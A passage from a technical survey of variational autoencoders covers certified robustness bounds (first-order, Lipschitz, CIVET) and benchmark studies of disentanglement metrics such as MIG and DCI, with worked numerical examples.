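The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. For a VAE, the reference point is the reconstruction that the decoder produces from the mean code μ(x), so it contains no noise. The margin R(x) is the radius within which every perturbation meets the condition. Replacing ½ with a higher probability gives a stricter guarantee.

The user also chooses r, which must be large enough to allow for the encoder's noise. This noise scatters the reconstructions, and if half or more of them land further than r from the reference point, the condition fails even without a perturbation. Where the decoder is roughly linear, r is large enough if r² exceeds twice the expected squared scatter. Camuto and colleagues call this requirement necessary, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. For a single Gaussian output, the requirement sets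 r above 1.41 standard deviations, although any r above 0.67 standard deviations is enough.

r-robustness compares a model's output with the same model's earlier output and not with the input. A fully collapsed VAE, which decodes everything to the same blurred average, is r-robust to every perturbation for any r. A large margin is therefore good news only if the reconstructions are also accurate.

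### A first-order bound on the margin

Camuto and colleagues derived a lower bound on the margin:

R(x) ≥ σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the encoder's smallest standard deviation for the input x, and p is the probability that an unperturbed reconstruction stays within r. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. J is the encoder Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to the input, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

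The proof treats the codes for x as a Gaussian cloud, which a perturbation shifts without changing its shape. At first, a fraction p of the cloud lies in the region that decodes to within r of the reference point. The guarantee holds until this fraction falls to one half. The fraction falls fastest if the edge of the region is a flat plane at right angles to the cloud's narrowest direction, in which case a shift of σ_min × Φ⁻¹(p) brings the cloud's centre onto the plane. This argument comes from randomized smoothing, which certifies classifiers by adding noise to their inputs. Camuto and colleagues then translate the shift back to the input using the fact that, to first order, a perturbation δ moves the centre μ by at most ‖J‖ × ‖δ‖, where J is the Jacobian of μ.

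With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.975 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 × 1.96 / 0.5 ≈ 0.39. For any perturbation shorter than 0.39, the reconstruction stays within r more than half the time.

Doubling the noise would double the bound if p stayed the same, but more noise also scatters the reconstructions more widely. Suppose the VAE has one latent variable and a linear decoder whose output moves by 10 for each unit change in the code, with r = 2.24 and the norm of the encoder Jacobian still 0.5.

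| Encoder standard deviation | p | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99999 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.15 |

At a standard deviation of 0.4, fewer than half of the unperturbed reconstructions lie within r. The probit is then negative, and so is the bound, so it guarantees nothing. In this example, with the decoder held fixed, more noise never raises the bound, which is largest when the noise is close to zero. If noise makes a VAE more robust, it must do so through training, by producing a decoder that tolerates scattered codes or an encoder with a smaller Jacobian.

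The bound relies on two approximations. The first is that the perturbation changes only the encoder's mean, not its standard deviation. Camuto and colleagues tested this by attacking VAEs trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 25 inputs for each model, and found that most of the damage came from changes to the mean. The second is that the Jacobian at x describes the encoder, which is accurate only near x. In a network with ReLU activations, it is exact within the linear region around x, but beyond that region the formula leaves out terms of unknown size. The bound is therefore a strict guarantee only if that region contains the whole ball and p, which in practice is estimated by sampling, is correct.

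Across five networks and 25 inputs, the bound rose almost in proportion to the margins that Camuto and colleagues estimated by attacking the models. These estimates can be too high because an attack may miss the worst perturbation.

### Why a larger β widens the margin

For a given decoder, the best encoder distribution for a β-VAE has a simple form. Dividing the β-VAE objective by β gives an ordinary ELBO in which the log-likelihood has weight 1/β. The optimum is therefore the posterior that belongs to this weakened likelihood:

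q(z|x) ∝ p(z) × p(x|z)^(1/β)

Statisticians call this a tempered posterior. Suppose a standard Gaussian prior has precision (inverse variance) 1 and the likelihood contributes precision 99 when β = 1. The precisions add up to 100, so the standard deviation of the code is 0.1. With β = 4, the likelihood contributes only 24.75, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.20. With β = 10, it is about 0.30. As β grows without limit, the encoder distribution approaches the prior.

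Raising β should also shrink the encoder Jacobian. Camuto and colleagues start from Kumar and Poole's approximation of the β-VAE objective, in which β multiplies a penalty on the Jacobian applied to the input. Larger noise and a smaller Jacobian both enlarge the first-order bound, as long as p stays high enough.

Their experiments on MNIST agree with this. As β rose, the encoder variance increased, the Jacobian norm fell and the estimated margins grew across the dataset. The original input also stayed likely under the model after stronger attacks. (Captions in the paper's appendix describe the Jacobian norm as increasing with β, which contradicts the main text and is probably an error.) If β is too large, the reconstructions become so poor that the model fails the r-robustness condition even without a perturbation. The smallest r that a model could satisfy rose with β, so a comparison at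 one fixed r doesn't fully show the harm from raising β.

Camuto and colleagues tested the noise more directly by training MNIST models with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every encoder standard deviation. With r = 4, the estimated margin grew with the constant, and the models with more noise were also more robust to random noise in the input. Each model's encoder and decoder could adapt to its noise level during training, unlike the fixed decoder in the table. The experiment supports claim (b) as a statement about training, but it does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the smoother networks that training with noise may produce. The researchers also tried penalising the Jacobian directly, but this made the models worse at generating data, which prevented a fair comparison.

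### A certificate from Lipschitz constants

The first-order bound can be computed only after training, one input at a time. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, derived a certificate from quantities that a designer sets in advance. These are the Lipschitz constant a of the decoder, the Lipschitz constant b of the encoder mean, and a list σ of encoder standard deviations that is the same for every input. The user also sets a required probability ε, which has nothing to do with the sampling noise written ε in the reparameterisation trick. The margin for every possible input is then at least

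√[(1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²] / b

Two reconstructions are within r of each other if their codes are within r/a, because the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor of a. The VAE draws one code for the original input and another, independently, for the perturbed input. The means of the two codes differ by at most b‖δ‖, and the noise in both draws adds to the expected squared distance between them, which is at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖². By Markov's inequality, the probability that the distance exceeds r/a is at most this sum divided by (r/a)². Requiring that probability to be at most 1 − ε and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula.

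With r = 4, a = b = 2, ε = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the expression under the root is 0.5 × 4 − 0.04 = 1.96, so the root is 1.4 and the margin is 0.7. Barrett and colleagues derive a second formula from a tail bound for the chi-squared distribution, and certify whichever margin is larger. For these numbers, the chi-squared formula gives a margin of about 0.66 with ten latent variables and 0.88 with two.

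Applying the certificate requires building networks with known Lipschitz constants. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Barrett and colleagues make each weight matrix orthonormal during training, so that it stretches no distance. They combine it with the GroupSort activation function, which sorts small groups of values and does not stretch distances either. Then they multiply every layer's output by the same factor, which is 2 for a three-layer network with a constant of 8.

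They tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with r = 8 and ε = 0.5. Every margin they estimated by attack was larger than the certified one, as expected. On the MNIST inputs they tested, the constrained models had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE. Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller constants made the reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the models no more robust than standard VAEs.

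The guarantees are weak. With a = b = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula certifies perturbations up to a length of 0.22. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 0.008 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The permitted change in the output is large by comparison. A typical MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of about 9, so a reconstruction that has moved by 8 may no longer show the same digit. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often loose and suggest that this may be unavoidable for a guarantee made before training.

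Reconstruction quality fell as the estimated margin rose. The constrained encoders also spread their codes far beyond the prior, perhaps because a decoder whose output can change only slowly with the code needs distant codes to produce different images. Codes sampled from the prior are then unlike those the decoder was trained on. Giving the divergence term extra weight, as in a β-VAE, reduced the spread.

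### Why noise raises one bound and lowers the other

σ multiplies the margin in the first-order bound but is subtracted in the Lipschitz certificate. These results are compatible because they compare different things.

Camuto and colleagues compare a noisy reconstruction of the perturbed input with a fixed, noise-free reference. Their bound depends on the particular decoder's tolerance through p, which they measure. If a decoder has learned to give much the same output for scattered codes, p stays high as the noise grows, and the bound rises. Barrett and colleagues compare two independent noisy reconstructions, so the noise enters twice and can only increase the distance between them. The only property of the decoder they use is the most it can stretch a distance, so their bound does not account for tolerance that the decoder has learned. With a fixed linear decoder, which stretches every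 distance by the same factor, the first-order bound also falls as the noise grows.

Barrett and colleagues also trained models with different fixed values of ‖σ‖ to measure the effect of the noise. The estimated margins changed little with the noise but a great deal with the Lipschitz constants. Their formula behaves the same way in the worked example, where doubling ‖σ‖ to 0.2 lowers the margin from 0.70 to 0.68, whereas doubling both Lipschitz constants lowers it to 0.17. For claim (b), this suggests that robustness comes mainly from smooth networks. Noise may help an ordinary VAE become smooth, but it adds little once the designer has imposed smoothness directly.

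The Lipschitz certificate assumes that the VAE samples its code at test time as well as in training. Barrett and colleagues consider this reasonable under attack, since sampling may protect whatever uses the output. A user who decodes only the mean code can drop the noise from the calculation. The output then moves by at most a × b × ‖δ‖, so in the worked example it is certain to stay within r for any perturbation of length up to 1. The first-order bound can't be adapted to this case, because without sampling there is no p to measure.

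### Verifying networks with random outputs

Another approach calculates what a particular network can output when its input varies within a given range. For ordinary networks, a verifier looks for the worst output over all permitted inputs. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) explained in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* why this fails for VAEs. A Gaussian code can take any value, however improbable, and a decoder may produce nonsensical outputs for extreme codes, so the worst case over all draws is meaningless.

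Dvijotham and colleagues required a property to hold only with high probability. They bounded the chance of failure by adding the probability that the code falls outside a chosen box to an upper bound on the probability of failure for codes inside it. This sum is a valid bound for any box, so an optimiser can search for the box that makes it smallest. They tested the method on a neural process, a related model that learns a distribution over functions. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 units, and they obtained upper and lower limits that each held with at least 99% probability.

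*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general method that allows both the input and the network to be random. It treats the network as a chain of layers, in which each layer's distribution must follow from the one before. Computing the exact worst case is intractable, so the method drops these requirements and adds a penalty for violating them. Earlier verifiers used penalties that were linear in the activations, but this method allows any function. Every function gives a valid upper bound on the worst case, and for properties defined by an average, the best function gives the exact answer. Finding the best function is also intractable, so in practice the paper uses simple ones.

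Berrada and colleagues tested their method on Bayesian networks, whose weights are random, and on dropout networks, which switch units off at random. For one Bayesian network trained on MNIST, they raised the share of images with certified classifications from 60.2% to 74.6%. For a dropout network distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from similar CIFAR-100 images, the earlier method guaranteed nothing, while theirs guaranteed a detection score (area under the curve) of 29.5%. Random guessing scores 50%, so this guarantee is too weak to use. The same network scored 67.4% when they attacked it, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. The method requires random quantities with a limited range, so they cut off the Gaussian weights at three standard deviations. A VAE's Gaussian code poses the same difficulty because its range is also unlimited.

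### CIVET, step by step

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of a box of codes into a training method called CIVET, which needs neither Lipschitz constraints nor a fixed encoder variance.

The method begins with a box of inputs in which each pixel may change by up to a set amount, then uses interval bound propagation to carry the box through the encoder. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how each linear layer maps the centre of the box as usual and multiplies its widths by the absolute values of the weights. If a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The bounds always contain the true output, but they are often too wide because the intervals ignore dependencies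 between quantities. If two units both equal x₁, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2.

At the end of the encoder, each latent variable has a range of possible means and a range of possible standard deviations. The next step is to find an interval of codes that contains at least, say, 95% of the probability for every Gaussian in those ranges. The interval extends equally far beyond both ends of the range of means. Xu and colleagues prove that the Gaussians with the least probability inside such an interval are those with the smallest or largest mean and the largest standard deviation. Only these need checking, and a binary search finds the required width. In their example, the mean lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation lies between 1 and 2, and the interval runs from −3.54 to 4.54.

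With several latent variables, the intervals form a box, and the probability of staying inside it is the product of the probabilities for the individual intervals. For 32 latent variables to stay in the box 95% of the time, each has to stay in its interval 99.84% of the time. Even if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, each interval would have to extend 3.16 standard deviations to either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a single variable.

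Finally, interval bound propagation carries the box of codes through the decoder and gives an upper limit on the reconstruction error for every code in the box. The code falls in the box at least 95% of the time, whichever permitted perturbation an attacker chooses, so the error stays below this limit at least that often. The decoder is deterministic given a code, so this step needs no new theory.

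Every step is differentiable, so training can reduce the limit directly. Because a single large box gives a loose limit, Xu and colleagues average over three boxes that hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability. They weight each box by the probability it adds, which is 0.65 for the smallest and 0.15 for each of the other two. They train with the ordinary VAE loss alone at first, then phase in the certified loss while enlarging the input box.

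### What CIVET certifies

Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with standard training and with adversarial training, in which the model also trains on attacked inputs. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on clean images, the certified limit at 95% probability, and the error under two attacks, one targeting the code and the other the reconstruction.

| Data and largest pixel change | Training | Clean | Certified | Attack on code | Attack on reconstruction |
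|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0764 | 0.0922 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0154 | 0.0386 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0163 | 0.0261 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0340 | 0.0216 | 0.0188 |
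| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 | 0.0093 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 |

On MNIST with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the certified error is 0.1426 with standard training, 0.0648 with adversarial training and 0.0089 with CIVET. An all-black image would have an error of about 0.11, so the guarantee for the standard VAE doesn't rule out an output as bad as a black image.

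A high certified error does not prove that a model is fragile, because the true worst-case error lies between the error that an attack achieves and the certified limit. For CIVET on MNIST at 0.1, that range is narrow, from 0.0078 to 0.0089. For adversarial training it runs from 0.0102 to 0.0648, and much of the gap may come from loose intervals. CIVET therefore makes the model both more resistant and easier to certify. Its advantage over adversarial training is smaller under attack than in certified error, and adversarial training has the lower error under attack in three of the eight comparisons.

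CIVET's guarantees are far stronger than the Lipschitz margins reported for MNIST. A change of 0.1 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 2.8, compared with 0.22 in the Lipschitz example. A mean squared error of 0.0089 puts the output about 2.6 from the original image, whereas Barrett and colleagues allowed the output to move by 8. CIVET also measures the error against the original input, so a collapsed model cannot get a low error by always giving the same output. However, the Lipschitz certificate covers every possible input in advance, and CIVET's limit must be computed separately for each one.

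The difference was smaller in a comparison that used the same error measure and similar networks. For fully connected MNIST models at a pixel change of 0.1, the certified error was 0.0253 with Lipschitz constraints and 0.0230 with CIVET. At 0.3, the Lipschitz model did slightly better, with 0.0486 against CIVET's 0.0507. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, CIVET had a certified error of 0.0153 and a clean error of 0.0062, compared with 0.0267 and 0.0112 for the Lipschitz model.

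Xu and colleagues also trained a VAE that predicts the wireless channel from a base station to a phone, a system that a radio attack had already degraded. They report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. If an attacker can alter the input by up to 25% of its average amplitude, the certified ratio is −2.35 dB with standard training, 3.17 dB with adversarial training and 13.88 dB with CIVET. The error has 1.7 times the signal's power at −2.35 dB and about 4% of the signal's power at 13.88 dB. On clean inputs, CIVET lowers the ratio from 17.79 to 15.82 dB, which raises the error from 1.7% to 2.6% of the signal's power.

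CIVET performs worse on clean images as the perturbation grows. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its clean error is about 50% higher than that of standard training. Training with CIVET took 296 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 45 for standard training, 68 for adversarial training and 73 for the Lipschitz VAE. Using only the largest of the three boxes cut this to 86 minutes, but raised the clean error to 0.0075 and the certified error to 0.0219. Combining CIVET with a method that propagates a small box around an attacked input lowered the clean error to 0.0054 and left the certified error almost unchanged, at 0.0151.

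The remaining 5% of draws have no guarantee. This may be acceptable for a system that uses one sample per input, but if it draws 30, the guaranteed probability that all of them stay within the limit is only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

### Later certificates and the size of certified models

Papers published since CIVET have mostly certified other properties. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies a classifier's label, using an encoder whose codes nearly follow a mixture of Gaussians. *diffGHOST* (2026) bounds how far a VAE decoder's output can vary over a box of codes by multiplying the decoder's Lipschitz constant in the box by half the box's diagonal. This bound could serve as the decoder half of a robustness certificate, but the paper uses it to decide how much noise to add to synthetic travel records for privacy. The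 certificate in *RST* (2026) concerns whether a VAE's latent variables carry prescribed information.

*Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (2026) is the work closest to CIVET. It bounds the reconstruction error of an encoder and decoder for electromagnetic fields by dividing the range of one steering angle into 100,000 intervals and propagating each through both networks. The bound holds for every angle in the range, including those that a test on sample points would miss. However, it applies only to models with a single latent variable and to fields produced by changing the angle, not to arbitrary perturbations.

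The certified VAEs are small. Barrett and colleagues used three-layer networks with 512 units per hidden layer and ten latent variables, and trained them all on a 2017 laptop. In CIVET's image models, the encoder and decoder each have three convolutional layers and one linear layer, with 32 or 64 latent variables between them. In its wireless model, each has seven linear layers. The largest images are 32 by 32 pixels, and judging by the layer sizes, none of the models has more than a few million weights. Outside VAEs, *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), extends Lipschitz-based certificates to models with a billion parameters.

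## Benchmark experiments with known factors

The theorems do not establish how often ordinary training finds readable latent variables. To measure this, researchers generate images from factors they choose, train a VAE on the images alone, and score how closely the latent variables correspond to the factors.

### The datasets

The most widely used dataset, dSprites, contains small white shapes on a black background. A program draws one image for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which makes 737,280 images. Shapes3D shows an object in a coloured room and has six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size, shape and viewing angle. Cars3D contains rendered cars, and SmallNORB contains photographs of toys taken from different angles and under different lighting.

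These datasets are favourable to claim (a) because their factors are few and independent by construction. Success on them may not carry over to ordinary photographs, but a method that fails on them is unlikely to do better there. When computing a score, researchers usually use the encoder's mean μ as the code and ignore σ.

### The mutual information gap

Along with the β-TCVAE, Chen and colleagues proposed a score called the mutual information gap (MIG). It starts from the mutual information between a latent variable and a factor, the amount by which knowing the latent variable reduces uncertainty about the factor. Dividing this by the factor's entropy scales it to between 0 (no information) and 1 (the latent variable determines the factor). Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally common values, so its entropy is ln 32, or about 3.47 nats. A latent variable that indicates only whether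 the shape is in the left or right half of the image provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information, so its normalised value is 0.2.

For each factor, the MIG takes the largest normalised value among the latent variables and subtracts the second largest. The score is the average of these gaps over all K factors:

MIG = (1/K) × sum over factors v of [I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v)] / H(v)

The subtraction makes the score sensitive to rotation. In the disc model whose axes were rotated by 45°, both latent variables are equally informative about position, so the gap for position is zero even though the full code determines position. The gap also shrinks if two latent variables duplicate each other.

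### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores, now known together as DCI. They train a separate predictor for each factor, with the whole code as input, and record how important each latent variable is to each prediction. These importances form a table R, with a row for each latent variable and a column for each factor.

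Disentanglement measures whether a latent variable is important for only one factor. Each latent variable's score is 1 minus the entropy of its row of R, normalized to sum to 1. The entropy uses logarithms to base K, the number of factors, so that a latent variable equally important for all factors scores 0. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each latent variable's share of the total importance, so unused latent variables do not affect it.

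Completeness measures whether a single latent variable captures a factor. The calculation is the same, but it uses the columns of R and logarithms to base L, the number of latent variables. In the original paper, informativeness is the prediction error, so lower is better, but many later papers report accuracy instead.

Suppose a model with four latent variables has been trained on images with three factors, and the normalised mutual information is as follows.

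| Latent variable | Position | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for position and 0.5 for both size and colour, so the MIG is 0.4.

For simplicity, we can use the same numbers as the importances. Then z₁ and z₂ each matter to one factor and have a disentanglement of 1. The shares for z₃ are 0, ½ and ½, with an entropy of log₃ 2 = 0.63, so its disentanglement is 0.37. The importances total 2.4, which gives weights of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42, and the overall disentanglement is 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.42 × 0.37 = 0.74. Size and colour each depend on one latent variable and have a completeness of 1. Position depends on two, with shares of 0.57 and 0.43, so its completeness is 0.51. The average completeness is 0.84.

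The same model scores 0.40, 0.74 or 0.84 depending on the metric, because the metrics are sensitive to different faults. The duplicate z₂ lowers the MIG and completeness but not disentanglement. The mixed variable z₃ lowers disentanglement but not the MIG, even though a person reading z₃ could not tell a change of size from a change of colour.

DCI scores also depend on the predictor. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five factors (two viewing angles and three colour channels). With a linear predictor, disentanglement was 0.67 for an ordinary VAE and 0.66 for a β-VAE with β = 6. With a random forest, the scores were 0.86 and 0.90. Changing the predictor affected the scores far more than raising β did. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) uses gradient-boosted trees instead, so scores from different papers are not directly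 comparable.

Perfect completeness may be impossible because the teapot's horizontal viewing angle runs around a circle, and no single Gaussian variable can represent a circle without a break. Several of the learned variables looked like sines and cosines of the angle. The number of latent variables also affects completeness, but not in a consistent direction. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), which applies DCI to a generative model that is not a VAE, reports that increasing the number of components from 10 to 30 lowered completeness on Shapes3D and raised it on Cars3D.

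### A benchmark of 12,600 models

Alongside their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues ran the largest comparison of disentanglement methods. They trained six kinds of VAE, including the β-VAE, the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih's version of the total correlation penalty), on seven datasets. Four were existing datasets, and three were versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes. They trained each method on each dataset with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent variables. The researchers computed six scores for each model, including the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

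Stronger regularisation generally reduced the total correlation of the sampled codes, as intended, but increased that of the mean codes. Only one method, which directly penalises correlation between the means, consistently avoided this. Encoder noise can hide dependence in the samples. Suppose the means of two latent variables have variance 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.8 to each. The samples then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.16. If both are Gaussian, their total correlation is 0.01 nats, compared with 0.51 for the means. Since people normally read the means, a low penalty during training does not guarantee that the values they read are independent.

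Random seeds had a large effect on the scores. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. A lucky run with a poor regularisation strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

No method consistently scored highest. Chen and colleagues had found that the β-TCVAE reliably achieved a higher MIG than the β-VAE on dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, but when Locatello and colleagues compared methods across seven datasets and six scores, the ranges for the different methods overlapped heavily. Locatello and colleagues fixed their six regularisation strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

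The variation between seeds would matter less if a user could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried four quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, divergence from the prior, the ELBO and total correlation. None tracked the disentanglement scores reliably. They also tried choosing the method and regularisation strength on one labelled dataset and using them on another, though this still leaves the user to choose a seed. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% on a different dataset, and 54.9% when the score also changed.

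The user therefore needs labels to find a disentangled model, and could have used those labels in training. These datasets have suitable structure, but training did not find it reliably. This is stronger evidence against claim (a) than the theorem, which does not rule out success on such data.

All the scores except modularity were positively correlated with each other, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other datasets. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores define disentanglement in systematically different ways. A single score on a single dataset with a few seeds is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

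When a user can name properties of interest, the scores can still guide the choice of β. Rossi (2025), in *Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection*, trained β-VAEs on real bank accounts and used each account's average behaviour over a year as the factors. As β rose from 1 to 10,000, the latent variables first became more specific but less detailed, then collapsed. No setting was best for every purpose. The analyst chose these factors to describe the accounts' behaviour, so a good score means the latent variables match those descriptions, but not necessarily the causes of the behaviour.

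### Removing the match between variance and factors

If VAEs succeed on the benchmarks because the uncorrelated encoder favours axes of differing variance, then slightly changing the variance while keeping the same factors should make them fail. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D.

The researchers first trained a β-VAE repeatedly on the original images and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. These two models encode the same images along different axes. The researchers froze both encoders so that the codes stayed the same, then trained a third network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern depended only on the image's factors and could change a pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D. They trained this network to make the images easier to reconstruct from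 the low-MIG model's entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the high-MIG model's disentangled code. They then trained new models from scratch on the altered images. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size instead of the pattern.

The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds. A deterministic autoencoder, whose axes are arbitrary, scored 0.09 on the original dSprites and 0.06 on the original Shapes3D.

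| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the designed pattern lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the score for arbitrary axes, while random noise of the same size did not lower it. The evidence from dSprites is weaker because noise alone also lowered most scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between dSprites images, which let noise hide minor factors such as orientation.

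The last two methods use the order of observations in time. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is a form of nonlinear ICA that has no variational objective, and the change in variance did not affect it. SlowVAE is a VAE with a proof of identifiability and a prior designed for slowly changing factors, yet its score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Using the order of observations was therefore not enough to protect a VAE from the change in variance.

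Retuning the regularisation strength recovered some of the lost score, but mainly in models that had stopped using some of their latent variables and so could not represent every factor. Zietlow and colleagues excluded those runs.

These alterations are a worst case because the researchers designed them to mislead VAEs. They show that good benchmark scores depend on a property of the images that is unrelated to which factors are the true ones. Whether natural data have this property is an open question, so a high score on Shapes3D is little reason to expect readable latent variables on new data.

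### Whether disentanglement helps with other tasks

Disentanglement might be worth pursuing even if it is hard to achieve, provided it makes later tasks easier. The usual argument is that a classifier needs fewer examples when each relevant property already has its own variable.

Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from the codes. They measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000, so a classifier that reached 60% and 80% respectively would have an efficiency of 0.75. More disentangled codes did not reliably have higher efficiency, but they tended to give higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to some extent, on Shapes3D. This was not the case on the other datasets. The researchers caution that some disentanglement scores may simply be higher for codes that contain more information, and that the result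 might differ for methods that disentangle reliably.

Results were more positive on a harder task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste et al. (2019) used dSprites and Shapes3D images to build puzzles like those in Raven's intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last picture missing and six possible answers. One to three factors, such as the object's colour, stay constant in every row, and the solver has to work out which ones from the two complete rows. The wrong answers break the pattern.

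"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) trained 360 VAEs on individual images from visual reasoning puzzles, and then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting codes. The networks learned from fewer examples when the codes were more disentangled. Most of the VAEs reconstructed their images well, so the difference probably came more from how the codes arranged the information than from how much they contained.

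*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with VAEs trained under weak supervision, using partial information such as which images share a factor. It found the same benefit, again only when the reasoning network had seen few examples. At that stage, lower reconstruction loss in the weakly supervised VAE was also associated with better reasoning. Reconstruction loss could therefore help in choosing which model to keep, which it could not do in unsupervised training.

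Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, studied a different benefit, fairness. They used the 12,600 benchmark models to train over 90,000 classifiers, each of which predicted one factor from a code. They treated another factor as a sensitive attribute that the classifier should ignore. Suppose a classifier predicts "large" for 50% of all objects, but for 60% of red ones and 40% of blue ones. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 10 percentage points, and the unfairness score is the average of these differences.

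Such shifts can occur even when size and colour are independent in the data. If one latent variable mixes the two, a classifier that uses it to predict size may also respond to colour. On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 15% to 25% for some models. Every disentanglement score except modularity correlated with lower unfairness on all seven datasets, and DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation.

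This is evidence that disentanglement improves fairness, but it does not establish causation. More disentangled codes also gave more accurate classifiers, and more accurate classifiers were fairer, so accuracy may explain some of the correlation between disentanglement and fairness. The researchers add that a different collection of models might give different correlations. The experiment also made the target and the sensitive factor independent, but attributes such as income and ethnicity often are not.

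### Methods that add structure

Since the benchmark, several researchers have pursued disentanglement without relying on the VAE's prior. *Advancing Regularization Methods for Interpretable and Robust Deep Learning* (Yeats, 2024) describes NashAE, a deterministic autoencoder with no fixed prior. During training, small networks learn to predict the latent variables from one another, while the encoder learns to make this difficult. Yeats reports that NashAE finds the true number of factors more reliably than existing methods.

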